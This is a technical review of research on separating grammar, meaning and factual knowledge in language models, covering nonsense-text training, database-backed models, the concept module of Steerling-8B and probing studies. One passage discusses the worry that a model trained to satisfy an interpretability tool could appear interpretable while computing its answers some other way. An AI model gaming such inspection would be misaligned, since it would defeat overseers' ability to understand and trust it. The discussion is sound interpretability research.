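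Researchers had mostly used nonsense sentences to test models. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) notes that such sentences remove hints about which nouns usually go with which verbs, and leaves open how training on them would affect what a model learns. Winston and Kolter's experiment addresses a version of this question. According to their model card, *GPT-BERT (SAMBAL)* (2026), they trained a transformer with 12 layers and 384 numbers per representation on an altered version of a 10-million-word corpus. As a baseline, they trained the same design on the unaltered corpus, so the two models differed only in their training text.

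The models trained on nonsense did about as well as the standard ones on two tests of grammar, SyntaxGym and BLiMP. BLiMP consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "Betsy is eager to sleep" and "Betsy is easy to sleep", and a model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability (Warstadt, 2023). BLiMP covers 67 contrasts, with 1,000 pairs for each.

The models trained on nonsense text scored at chance on the test of world knowledge described in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), which covers basic social, physical and relational concepts rather than names and dates. Passing it requires knowing what words mean, and nonsense text mostly removes those meanings because "sailor" and "theorem" appear in the same places. SAMBAL therefore removes meaning along with facts, leaving syntax, and does not separate command of the language from knowledge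 of the world. How much the method removed also depends on the baseline, because a small model trained on 10 million ordinary words may not know much about the world either.

Winston and Kolter also tested the models on pairs of sentences that set grammar against plausibility. One such pair would be "The theorem barks at the postman", which is grammatical but absurd, and "The dog bark at the postman", which is sensible but ungrammatical. The models trained on nonsense favoured the grammatical sentence, and the standard models favoured the plausible one. This shows that both grammar and plausibility influence a standard model's output, but not that its representations mix them. A sentence's probability depends on every word in it, so even a model with perfectly separate directions for grammar and plausibility would favour the second sentence if the absurd subject lowered the probability more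 than the agreement error did.

The representations in the models trained on nonsense also reflected syntax more, relative to vocabulary, than the representations in the standard models. This is expected, since training on nonsense does little to make a model encode anything about a content word except its grammatical behaviour. The result doesn't show where the models would represent facts if they had learned any.

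With little training data, a 5-million-parameter model trained on nonsense matched a 30-million-parameter baseline trained on the same amount of text. One explanation is that a standard model uses much of its capacity for associations between words. Another is that nonsense text makes grammar easier to learn, because little else in it helps to predict the next word. In either case, the reduction in model size applies only to grammar, since the smaller model could not learn what words mean from nonsense text.

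Mita and colleagues also found that training first on structure without words sped up learning from web text. They trained a model of one billion parameters for 500 steps on strings of brackets, grammatical labels and markers for moved phrases, and then on ordinary web text. On average, it needed 29% fewer steps, including the first 500, to match the loss of a model trained for 25,000 steps on web text alone. Starting with random tokens gave no such reduction. The early training on structure did not improve the model's grammar, as its final BLiMP score was 0.755, compared with 0.758 for the model trained only on web text.

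Finally, Winston and Kolter adapted their models to new domains and found that the ones trained on nonsense adapted quickly with minimal exposure. The model card lists PubMed, a collection of medical papers' abstracts, among the adaptation texts. The adaptation method was LoRA, which leaves each chosen weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + (α/r)BA

With r = 32, the update to a 384 × 384 matrix has 24,576 trainable numbers instead of 147,456. The word embeddings were also trained, which makes sense because the model has to learn what the words mean before it can learn facts expressed in them.

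With this arrangement, the added knowledge can be removed by subtracting the update and restoring the old embeddings, which recovers exactly the model that knew almost nothing. But keeping the weights separate does not guarantee that grammar and medical knowledge occupy separate directions in the hidden states. The update alters the same hidden states that carry the grammar, so the adapted model could mix the two as thoroughly as any other model. Looking for a double dissociation between them in its hidden states would test this directly.

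### Grammar that depends on meaning

The pair about Betsy shows where nonsense text could fail. "Eager" and "easy" are both adjectives, so swapping words by their part-of-speech tags treats them as interchangeable. But in "Betsy is eager to sleep", Betsy does the sleeping, while "easy" needs a sentence like "Betsy is easy to please", in which someone else does the pleasing. The swap hides this difference from the model, as it does with "seems" and "wants" in Ravfogel's method.

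An average score can hide such a loss. If a model fell from 90% to 50% on one of BLiMP's 67 contrasts and stayed the same on the rest, its average would fall by only 0.6 points. Near-equal averages are therefore good evidence that a model retains most of the grammar BLiMP tests, but they don't rule out large losses on the few contrasts that depend most on meaning.

Other constructions depend more heavily on meaning. "He can't run a mile, let alone a marathon" works because a marathon is longer than a mile. Replacing the nouns to get "He can't run a spoon, let alone a theorem" keeps the form, but the sentence no longer makes sense because the new nouns don't form a scale. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reports that models with about 400 million parameters can learn what such constructions mean, but much later in training than they learn the form.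 Smaller models, and models trained on about as much text as a person encounters, fell clearly short on both. Winston and Kolter's models have far fewer than 400 million parameters, so their baseline had probably not learned much of this kind of grammar. If so, comparing other models with that baseline could not reveal whether they had lost it.

Meaning depends on grammar too. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) ran the reverse experiment, training GPT-2 and RoBERTa on text with the syntactic information removed. This damaged the models' representations of verbs more than removing information about which words occur together. The damage was greater for mental verbs than for physical ones, presumably because a verb like "think" is easier to recognise from the clause that follows it than from the nouns around it. For nouns, removing the information about which words occur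 together did more damage.

Replacing words to make nonsense text cannot remove all the meaning and keep all the grammar. If "think" can appear wherever "repair" does, many of the sentences will be ungrammatical. If "think" can replace only verbs that take the same kinds of clause, the sentences will be grammatical, but the model will also learn part of what "think" means. Stricter replacement rules therefore preserve more of both the grammar and the meaning.

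### Moving facts into a database

Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs), first developed in 2025, learn from ordinary text, so they can learn what words mean. They are meant not to learn specific facts, which they look up in an external database while generating text.

The developers first had GPT-4o mark the facts in 2,000 passages. Each fact consists of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. GPT-4o sometimes wrote queries that used information from later in the passage, which a model writing from left to right would not have. To remove these, the developers discarded the queries that another model predicted least well. They then trained a smaller annotator, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and used it to mark the rest of their Wikipedia text, which gave them a database of 54.6 million facts.

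"Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930" would go through the process as follows, if we follow only the date:

1. The annotator inserts a query and its answer before the date: "Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in (look up: Pluto, year of discovery → 1930) 1930."
2. The fact "Pluto, year of discovery, 1930" goes into the database.
3. The model trains on the annotated sentence. Its loss covers the query and the ordinary text, but leaves out the value inside the brackets and the marker that closes them.
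4. When the trained model later writes about Pluto, it produces the query, the database supplies the closest match, and the model continues from there.

The training loss is

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every token t that is not a looked-up value or a closing marker

The date appears twice in the annotated sentence, and only its first appearance is left out of the loss. Suppose the model gives "1930" a probability of 0.01 just after writing the query. Including that token would add −ln 0.01 = 4.6 to the loss, and the model could reduce this only by memorising the year. By the second appearance, the date is already in the text a few tokens back, so if the model copies it with a probability of 0.99, the loss is just 0.01. Training therefore rewards the model for looking up facts and copying them, with little pressure to memorise them.

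Some knowledge can still enter the weights, because the loss includes the queries and any facts that the annotator missed. In biographies of the footballer Ko Itakura, for example, two of the LMLMs queried the database for his "Position" right after the words "Ko Itakura is the". The database had not yet returned anything, so the models must have either memorized that he plays a sport or inferred it from his name. Later in one of these biographies, the database returned a club's name where the sentence needed a date, and the model generated a date itself.

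The developers compared LMLMs with standard models of the same sizes, also trained on Wikipedia. In the biography test, a program splits each generated biography into single claims and calculates the percentage that a trusted source supports. In the completion test, the model finishes a factual statement and is marked correct if the answer is among the first five content words it generates.

| Parameters | Biographies: standard | Biographies: LMLM | Biographies: LMLM without database | Completions: standard | Completions: LMLM | Completions: LMLM without database |
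|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 10.7 | 20.6 | 14.9 | 41.2 | 54.6 | 32.0 |
| 176 million | 10.1 | 30.6 | 11.3 | 46.3 | 54.1 | 34.9 |
| 355 million | 14.4 | 23.9 | 10.4 | 44.9 | 58.7 | 36.4 |
| 382 million | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |

The database made every LMLM more accurate than its standard counterpart, and disconnecting it removed the advantage on completions. The developers interpret this as evidence that the models look facts up rather than memorise them. But without the database, the LMLMs' completion scores were still 74% to 81% of the standard models' scores, and the two smaller LMLMs did better than the standard models on biographies. The developers acknowledge that some facts remained in the weights. The scores do not measure how many, because some completions are easy to guess, such as "actor" for an Indian born in 1968.

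Moving facts into a database did not detectably harm language understanding. On five multiple-choice tests of common sense and simple science, the LMLMs averaged 37.0% to 37.8% and the standard models 36.3% to 37.7%. Guessing would score 30.7%, so the scores of models this small had little room to fall. These tests also depend on general knowledge of how people and objects behave, which an LMLM must still learn in its weights. Its database stores names, dates and similar details, while SAMBAL removes almost everything except grammar.

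Deleting a fact's database entry can make an LMLM forget it. The developers tested this on 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers, by deleting 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never trained on the deleted part, and the LMLM's other abilities were unaffected. The strongest competing method, which trains a model away from the unwanted answers, reduced the model's general accuracy. The experiment favours databases, though, because the developers assumed that theirs contained everything in the data about these authors. A fact about a real person may appear in many places, and deleting one entry does not affect a mention that the annotator missed.

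Writing each query as an entity and a relation also limits the facts that a model can look up. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later version, replaces the written query with a hidden state. The model writes a special token to mark that a fact comes next, and its final-layer vector at that token serves as the query. The database returns the text stored under the nearest vector. A contrastive loss trains the query to match the vector for a suitable question, such as "In what year did Clyde Tombaugh discover Pluto?"

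This design comes closer to separating facts from grammar inside the representation, but by token position rather than by direction. The loss excludes the fact itself, so the final layer has no word to predict at the special token. Its vector there can serve purely as a query, which must identify the missing fact but need not contain it. At every other token, a single vector still carries whatever the model needs to continue the text, with no directions reserved for facts.

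The new queries cover more kinds of text. From the same Wikipedia corpus, the newer method extracted about 240 million entries and the older one about 145 million. The newer model, which has 360 million parameters, had a lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) than a model of the same size trained on 40 times as much data. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, it performed about as well as GPT-4o-mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both are much larger models, though no longer current. The result measures the small model and its database together.

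Feldman and colleagues also mention MemSinks, which keeps memorised material inside the model but in its own parameters. This is closer to an internal separation than a database is, but as with LoRA, separate parameters need not produce separate directions in the hidden states. The section "Whether ordinary models store facts apart from wording" covers how ordinary models store facts.

### Separate segments for syntax and meaning

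An older language model kept both kinds of information inside the network and reserved part of each vector for syntax. In *Explicitly Modeling Syntax in Language Models*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2020) built a recurrent network that parses a sentence as it reads. Before predicting each word, it predicts where that word will attach to the parse tree built so far. They trained it on parsed sentences, with one loss for the tree and another for the words.

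In one version, they split every word embedding, memory slot and hidden state into a semantic segment of 300 or 400 numbers and a syntactic segment of 100. Within each layer, the new segments are

y_sem = A·x_sem + B·x_syn

y_syn = D·x_syn

The semantic segment receives information from both segments, but the syntactic segment receives none from the semantic one. The parser reads both, because meaning can resolve an ambiguous structure, but the researchers blocked the parsing loss's gradient from reaching the semantic segment. Parsing errors therefore change only the syntactic segment, while word-prediction errors change both.

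These rules control how the segments influence each other but not what each contains. Every word has its own 100 numbers in the syntactic segment, and the word-prediction loss trains them too, so they can store some of the word's meaning. The loss does not penalize this leakage. The concept module in Steerling-8B is a recent and much larger attempt to reserve part of a representation ("A large language model trained on labelled concepts").

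Shen and colleagues found that the entangled version, with no division between the segments, predicted text better when the test text came from the same source as the training data. They attribute this to its freedom to divide its capacity between the two jobs as the data required. They also trained both versions on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on six collections of other English text. The separated version had lower perplexity on four of the six, which they describe as a small advantage, but the two versions' averages over all six were within 0.1 of each other (about 353.5). The entangled version parsed five of the six more accurately.

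The entangled model also did better on a set of 34 syntax tests, with an accuracy of 61.4% against 58.1% for the separated model. A version trained on meaningless trees that always branch to the left scored 51.3%, so the separated model kept about two-thirds of the benefit of learning real syntax. Some of the difference between the separated and entangled models may be due to size, because removing the connection from meaning to syntax also removes weights. In one configuration for which the paper lists both sizes, the separated model had 16.4 million parameters and the entangled one 17.8 million.

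## A large language model trained on labelled concepts

Shen and colleagues reserved part of each vector for syntax, but nothing in their training controlled what else the network stored there. Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, has a separate direction for each of thousands of concepts, trained using labelled text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the model and trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

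Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts fully masked, and at each step the model fills in the token it predicts with the highest confidence. The part that handles concepts also works in ordinary next-token models, and the researchers trained smaller models of both kinds.

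### Labels for topics and tone

The labels come from Atlas, a system Guide Labs built to produce them. Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each, and a language model from Mistral wrote about 500 million short tags for them, such as "anime" and "lighthearted". Atlas then grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had the Mistral model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,606 content concepts. The developers added fixed lists of about 80 tones, 38 demographic references and 8 categories relevant to alignment, for a total of 33,732 labels. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

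None of the four domains covers grammar or specific claims. Most content labels name topics, such as tenant-landlord relations, so "Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930" and the same sentence with the false date 1950 would presumably get the same labels. Content and tone are also not fully separated, because the tags used to form the content clusters included words for tone.

A language model can give a meaningless cluster a plausible name, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest lift, P(w | c)/P(w), which is how many times more common a word w is in chunks labelled with concept c than in all chunks. Nine people tried to name the concepts from these lists alone. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts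 without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

Atlas's names are therefore good summaries of the word lists. The human study did not test whether the labels fit the chunks. The researchers left that check mostly to the Mistral model, which rated the final labels 2.94 on average, on a scale where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present. The human study also sampled concepts by library subject, so it probably included few, if any, of the 80 tones.

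### The concept module

In an ordinary model, the logit of a token y is h·W_y, where h is the final hidden state and W_y is the token's output vector. Steerling-8B first passes h through a concept module, which rewrites it as a sum:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the contribution of the known (labelled) concepts, û is the contribution of unknown concepts that the model develops without labels, and ε is a residual. Two small networks, f and g, read h and give every concept an activation between 0 and 1:

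k = σ(f(h)) and u = σ(g(h))

where σ is the sigmoid function. Every concept also has a learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, and the module adds these vectors in proportion to their activations:

k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ and û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ

The residual is ε = h − k̂ − û. The model has 101,196 unknown concepts, three times as many as known ones. The final version uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones at each token.

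Because the output step is linear, the logit of y splits exactly into one term per concept plus the residual:

ℓ_y = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

Suppose the space has two dimensions and the model is choosing between "spotted" and "discovered". The content concept "astronomy" has the vector (2, 0) and an activation of 0.9, and the tone concept "casual" has the vector (−0.4, 2) and an activation of 0.5. Then k̂ = (1.6, 1.0). Let û = (0.2, 0.3) and ε = (0.1, 0.2), which gives h = (1.9, 1.5). If the output vectors are (1, 1) for "spotted" and (2, −0.5) for "discovered", the logits split like this:

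| Source | "spotted" | "discovered" |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 1.80 | 3.60 |
| Casual tone | 0.80 | −0.90 |
| Unknown concepts | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Residual | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Total | 3.40 | 3.05 |

The model gives "spotted" a higher logit than "discovered". If we set the casual activation to 0 and hold the other parts fixed, the logits become 2.60 for "spotted" and 3.95 for "discovered", so "discovered" becomes the more likely word.

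The totals would be exact for any set of concept vectors, even random ones, because adding the residual ε makes h̄ equal to h. With random vectors, though, nearly all of the logit might come from ε. To reduce the model's reliance on the residual, the researchers apply dropout, randomly removing the residual during training at a rate of 10% at first and 30% in the last 150 billion tokens.

In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described a version with no residual, so every prediction had to go through the concepts. They reported almost no loss of accuracy. When Madsen and colleagues tried a smaller model without the residual, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was about 31%, compared with 36% with it, so they kept the residual. One possible reason the results differ is that the later design confines the unknown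 concepts to 256 of the model's dimensions to save memory, which leaves more information for the residual to carry.

Steerling-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so its 33,732 known concepts cannot all lie at right angles to one another. A concept's reading and writing vectors also differ, as in Garg's account, because f detects the concept and Kᵢ expresses it.

### The training losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses, with equal weights:

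- **Language modelling.** This is the usual loss for predicting the masked tokens, computed from h̄.
- **Concept.** A label covers a whole chunk, so the model combines a concept's activations at the chunk's masked tokens into 1 − Πₜ(1 − k_{c,t}), the probability that concept c appears at least once. Three activations of 0.5 give 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The loss is the cross-entropy between this probability and the label.
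- **Reconstruction.** This is ‖û − (h − k̂*)‖², where k̂* is the known part computed from the true labels. It trains the unknown concepts to represent what the labels leave out.
- **Independence.** This is ‖ΨᵀΦ‖²/(d²(M − 1)), where the rows of Φ and Ψ are k̂ and û at M masked tokens, after subtracting their means, and d is the number of dimensions. It penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts.

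Earlier generative models of this type used an orthogonality loss to keep the known and unknown parts apart. Steerling-8B uses the independence loss instead. This loss detects only linear dependence, as in *RePercENT*, and its gradient changes only the unknown concepts. In the last stage of training, a second term also penalises covariance between the residual and the known part.

No loss term separates the known concepts from one another. Tone and content are both part of k̂, so if clinical prose is mostly about medicine, the vector for a clinical tone can also promote medical words without increasing the independence loss.

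The language modelling loss can also make a concept's activation carry information beyond its label, as when a "sports" concept also encodes gender. To limit this leakage, Madsen and colleagues sometimes replace the predicted activations with the true labels during training, with a probability that starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 during pretraining. In a smaller model, letting the probability fall to 0 during pretraining hardly affected capability, but the concept vectors matched their labels much less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. Prediction alone therefore seems to pull the concepts away from their labels.

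### How separation changes with scale

Madsen and colleagues track four measures on held-out text. Two are the concept and independence losses. Concept contribution is the share of a logit that comes from the concepts:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

For known-concept alignment, the Mistral model rates from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matches the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most.

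| Measure | Predicted from small models | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known-concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

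The predictions come from small models whose training compute varied by a factor of about 30. All four measures improved with compute, in both next-token and diffusion models. The concept and independence losses improved mainly with model size, and alignment mainly with the amount of text. These trends predicted most of Steerling-8B's mid-training scores well, though it used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of the small models.

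The trend for independence is the least certain. Steerling-8B did better than the predicted 2.16, which is based on total compute alone. But a formula that treats model size and amount of text separately fitted the small models more closely, and Steerling-8B did much worse than the 0.62 it predicted. The independence loss stayed low for the first two-thirds of pretraining and then rose sharply. The researchers attribute the rise to heavier masking and to the model's growing reliance on its own predicted concepts. Instruction tuning raised the loss again, to the highest value in the table, so the known and unknown parts overlap most in the version that people would use as an assistant.

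The concept loss is less informative than it looks, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. If a chunk has eight labels, assigning every concept the same tiny probability would give a loss of about 0.0022. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a detection score of 96.2%, which is a better sign that the model recognises its concepts. This is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a text with a concept receives a higher score for it than a text without it.

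Concept contribution has two weaknesses as a measure of how much of a prediction people can understand. It counts unknown concepts, which start without labels, as well as known ones. It also adds absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other still count. If the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, concept contribution is 10/11, or 91%, even though the final logit equals the residual's contribution.

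### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, and the others averaged 57.8%. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but was well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6% on a different set of tests and five other models averaged 45.4%.

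The models also differ in training text, compute and design, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of the concept module. Comparing models with and without the module is more informative. Ismail and colleagues trained three sizes of each kind of model with and without it, on the same text, and the pairs had nearly the same average accuracy throughout training. Madsen and colleagues likewise found a small offset that stayed fixed as scale increased. But their models could still pass information through the residual, and closing off that route clearly reduced accuracy. Making every prediction depend on concepts may therefore reduce accuracy more than adding the module does.

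### Whether tone can change by itself

The developers steer the model by adding a concept's own vector in the later layers. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tried this with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. The Mistral model scored how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well written it was. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. For a later test of 72 random concepts on the model after mid-training, Madsen and colleagues report a concept score of 1.247 and a quality score of 1.064, both on scales from 0 to 2.

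Neither test measures whether the rest of the content stayed the same or whether the claims remained true. Many of the examples are meant to change the subject, and one turns a neutral list of things to do before starting into advice on tenancy law. Neither test gives separate results for tone, and a random sample of 72 concepts would usually contain none of the 80 tones. So there is no evidence yet that changing a tone concept in Steerling-8B leaves content and factual accuracy unchanged. The independence loss is not evidence of this either, because it concerns known and unknown concepts.

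Editing the tone may also have side effects. Suppose the model's score for "Pluto" is 0.2 higher than its score for "Neptune", and the casual vector's dot product with the output vector is 0.5 higher for "Pluto". With an activation of 0.5, the casual tone adds 0.25 to the lead of "Pluto", so removing it puts "Neptune" ahead by 0.05. A tone edit is guaranteed to leave the choice unchanged only if the tone vector affects both names' scores equally, and none of the losses enforces this.

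The developers found a similar effect when they subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing". This lowered the logits of publishing words but raised those of unrelated words, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They now subtract only from the logits of words that a concept promotes. This prevents the unwanted boost but can still lower the logit of a correct word if the concept promotes it.

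Part of the training may even encourage the model to change content along with tone. During mid-training, the developers added concept vectors to the hidden states and rewarded the model for producing words with high lift for the added concept. The words with the highest lift for a clinical tone probably include medical terms as well as clinical phrasing. Researchers could test for this effect by asking the same factual questions with different tone concepts added and comparing the accuracy of the answers, as has been done for ordinary models ("Steering style and truth separately while a model writes").

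The 80 tones do not cover all of style either. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, revised 2026) lists British spelling among the concepts the model discovered without labels, so style is spread over both the known and the unknown parts.

### The argument over training for interpretability

Guide Labs justifies this design by arguing that standard training does not encourage representations that people can understand, so tools applied afterwards may find structure that the model does not use. Adebayo describes a test in which researchers replaced the last layer of an image classifier with random weights, and fifteen methods for showing which parts of a picture mattered still produced plausible explanations. Madsen and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders find different features when trained with different random seeds, and that two models with equal accuracy can work differently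 inside. Fixing the list of concepts before training at least keeps the terms used in explanations the same across training runs.

The opposing worry is that training a model to satisfy an inspection tool makes the tool less trustworthy. *simulus shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Steerling-8B could look interpretable even if the listed concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The concept loss rewards activations that match the labels, and a model could learn to produce such activations while computing its answers in some other way.

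The exact decomposition partly answers this objection. An activation is a factor in the logit, so changing it changes the logit by exactly the stated amount if the other parts stay fixed. But if the module recalculated the residual ε after the edit, ε would cancel the change and h̄ would again equal h. The decomposition therefore describes what an edit to the module would do, and it would be just as exact for an ordinary model with an arbitrary list of vectors.

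Other evidence suggests that the concepts do affect the model's output. According to Guide Labs, removing the residual from the trained model has only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the known and unknown concepts together contain most of the information needed for those tasks. The alignment score had reached 3.73 before any training that directly linked concept vectors to particular words, which suggests that the labels describe many of the vectors fairly well. Adebayo reports that suppressing concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. However, none of these results measures how much of the model's behaviour depends on the labelled concepts alone.

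The decomposition also covers only the last step. It doesn't explain how the 32 layers before it computed h or why they made a concept active. Ismail and colleagues trace activations back to words in the prompt with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each word, but this doesn't identify the computation in between.

Steering gave some evidence that the earlier layers do not always use the same directions as the output. After pretraining, about a third of the tested concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers added their vectors to the later layers. The researchers then trained the model to activate a concept when they added its vector. This training made steering more effective, but it also made the model's response to an added vector weaker evidence of how it uses the concept in ordinary text.

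The labels would explain little about factual claims even if the objection were wrong. "Astronomy" could be equally active in a sentence about the discovery of Pluto and one about the discovery of Neptune, and its vector would then add the same amount to the score for "1930" in both. To give the right year in each, the model must use more specific concepts, information that has leaked into the activations, the unknown concepts or the residual. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a contribution can be numerically correct even when the concept's name describes only part of what the concept encodes.

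## Syntax and meaning inside ordinary language models

Steerling-8B and the earlier sentence encoders separate properties because their training rewards it. Two studies from 2026 tested whether syntax and meaning are also separate in models trained without such a reward. Acevedo and colleagues removed one direction from each sentence's representation, chosen according to that sentence's structure or meaning. Saha and colleagues learned a single map and applied it to every sentence. Both found that syntax and meaning are largely separable in the representations, but neither measured the separation in the text the models write.

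### Averages that isolate syntax or meaning

Acevedo and colleagues worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the 2,098 English sentences in their data set, each 6 to 10 words long, to fit 96 word-class templates. For each sentence, they used language models to produce a "syntax twin" with the same template and an unrelated meaning, a paraphrase with a different structure, and translations into six languages. On average, the twins share about a tenth of their words with the originals.

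They then computed two averages, which they call centroids. A sentence's syntactic centroid S is the mean representation of all the twins that share its template. The twins differ in meaning, so averaging partly cancels their meanings and leaves mostly the template's contribution. The semantic centroid T is the mean representation of the sentence's six translations, which share its meaning but vary in words and structure. Neither average includes the sentence itself or its English paraphrase.

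To remove syntax from a representation X, they subtract its projection onto S:

X′ = X − (X·S / |S|²) S

To remove meaning, they use T instead of S. If X = (3, 1) and S = (2, 0), then X′ = (3, 1) − 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 1), which is perpendicular to S. Subtracting all of S would be misleading when X has almost no component along it, because this would add the same vector, −S, to both members of a pair and make them look more alike. The researchers saw this happen when they subtracted the vectors of Spanish translations from those of paired English paraphrases.

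Their measure of similarity compares the neighbourhoods in two matched sets of sentences, such as the originals and their twins:

similarity = 1 − (r₁ + r₂)/N

N is the number of pairs. To get r₁, they find each original's nearest neighbour among the originals, then rank how close that neighbour's partner is to the original's own partner, relative to the other partners. r₁ is the average of these ranks, and r₂ is the same average starting from the partners. If the two sets have unrelated layouts, each average is about N/2 and the similarity is 0. With 2,000 pairs, a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of 300.

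Syntax and meaning follow different patterns across DeepSeek-V3's layers. When the researchers joined the vectors of the last six tokens end to end, the similarity between sentences and their syntax twins stayed above 0.7 in every layer. Averaging the vectors instead, which discards token order, lowered the similarity, but it stayed above 0.4. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and it didn't clearly fall again until the last layer. Averaging raised the similarity between paraphrases, because they express the same content in a different order. Qwen2-7B showed a similar pattern. In Gemma 3 12B, similarity in meaning peaked earlier and then dipped.

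The high syntactic similarity in the first layers may not reflect sentence structure. Those layers have combined the words very little, but the vector for one determiner probably already resembles the vector for another. Two sentences with the same template can therefore match position by position before any layer has represented which words depend on which.

Acevedo and colleagues also tracked Pythia-6.9B through training, using checkpoints published by its developers. Very early in training, the syntactic centroids captured up to about half of the representations' squared length, with a sharp rise by step 512 of 143,000. The semantic centroids' share grew later and gradually. In the middle layers of the fully trained DeepSeek-V3, the two centroids together account for at most about 40% of the squared length. The rest may be syntax and meaning that a single average misses, or other kinds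 of information.

### What each removal damages

The researchers used two further tests to measure the effect of each removal. For syntax, they used a linear classifier to identify a sentence's template. For meaning, they checked how often the correct paraphrase was among the three closest to the sentence. The table gives the best score in any layer, from a single run of each test.

| Removed | DeepSeek-V3: template | DeepSeek-V3: paraphrase | Qwen2-7B: template | Qwen2-7B: paraphrase | Gemma 3 12B: template | Gemma 3 12B: paraphrase |
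|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Syntactic centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Random semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Random syntactic centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

In all three models, each removal lowered only the score it targeted. Removing the wrong sentence's centroid had little effect on either score. Removing syntax even made paraphrases slightly easier to find, perhaps because a sentence and its paraphrase have different templates, which push their representations apart. Meaning was removed much less completely than syntax, since recall of paraphrases stayed far above chance.

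The collapse in template accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers trained the classifier on the intact twins and then applied it to the altered sentences. Such a classifier can fail even when the altered sentences still contain the template information. Suppose templates A and B have centroids (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the classifier picks the template with the larger coordinate. It correctly assigns (3, 1) to A. Removing the direction of A's centroid leaves (0, 1), which the classifier assigns to B. But every A sentence now has 0 in its first coordinate and every B sentence has 0 in its second, so a classifier based on which coordinate is zero would always be right. Training a new classifier on the altered representations would be a better test, as it was for adversarial training.

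The side effects also look partly different under the neighbourhood measure. Removing the semantic centroids barely changed the similarity between syntax twins, which matches the table. However, removing the syntactic centroids clearly lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers, and by more than removing random syntactic centroids did. This same removal improved another measure of meaning.

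Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax also removes information that contributes to meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb. The difference between the measures may also matter, because recall only requires a sentence to be closer to its own paraphrase than to nearly all the others, while the neighbourhood measure also depends on how sentences with different meanings are arranged. Removing different directions from sentences with different templates can change that arrangement. Under either explanation, the evidence that syntax survives the removal of meaning is more consistent than the evidence that meaning survives the removal of syntax.

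Even the effect on syntax was not always specific. In the middle layers, when the researchers joined the tokens end to end, removing another template's centroid also strongly reduced the similarity between twins, which they do not explain.

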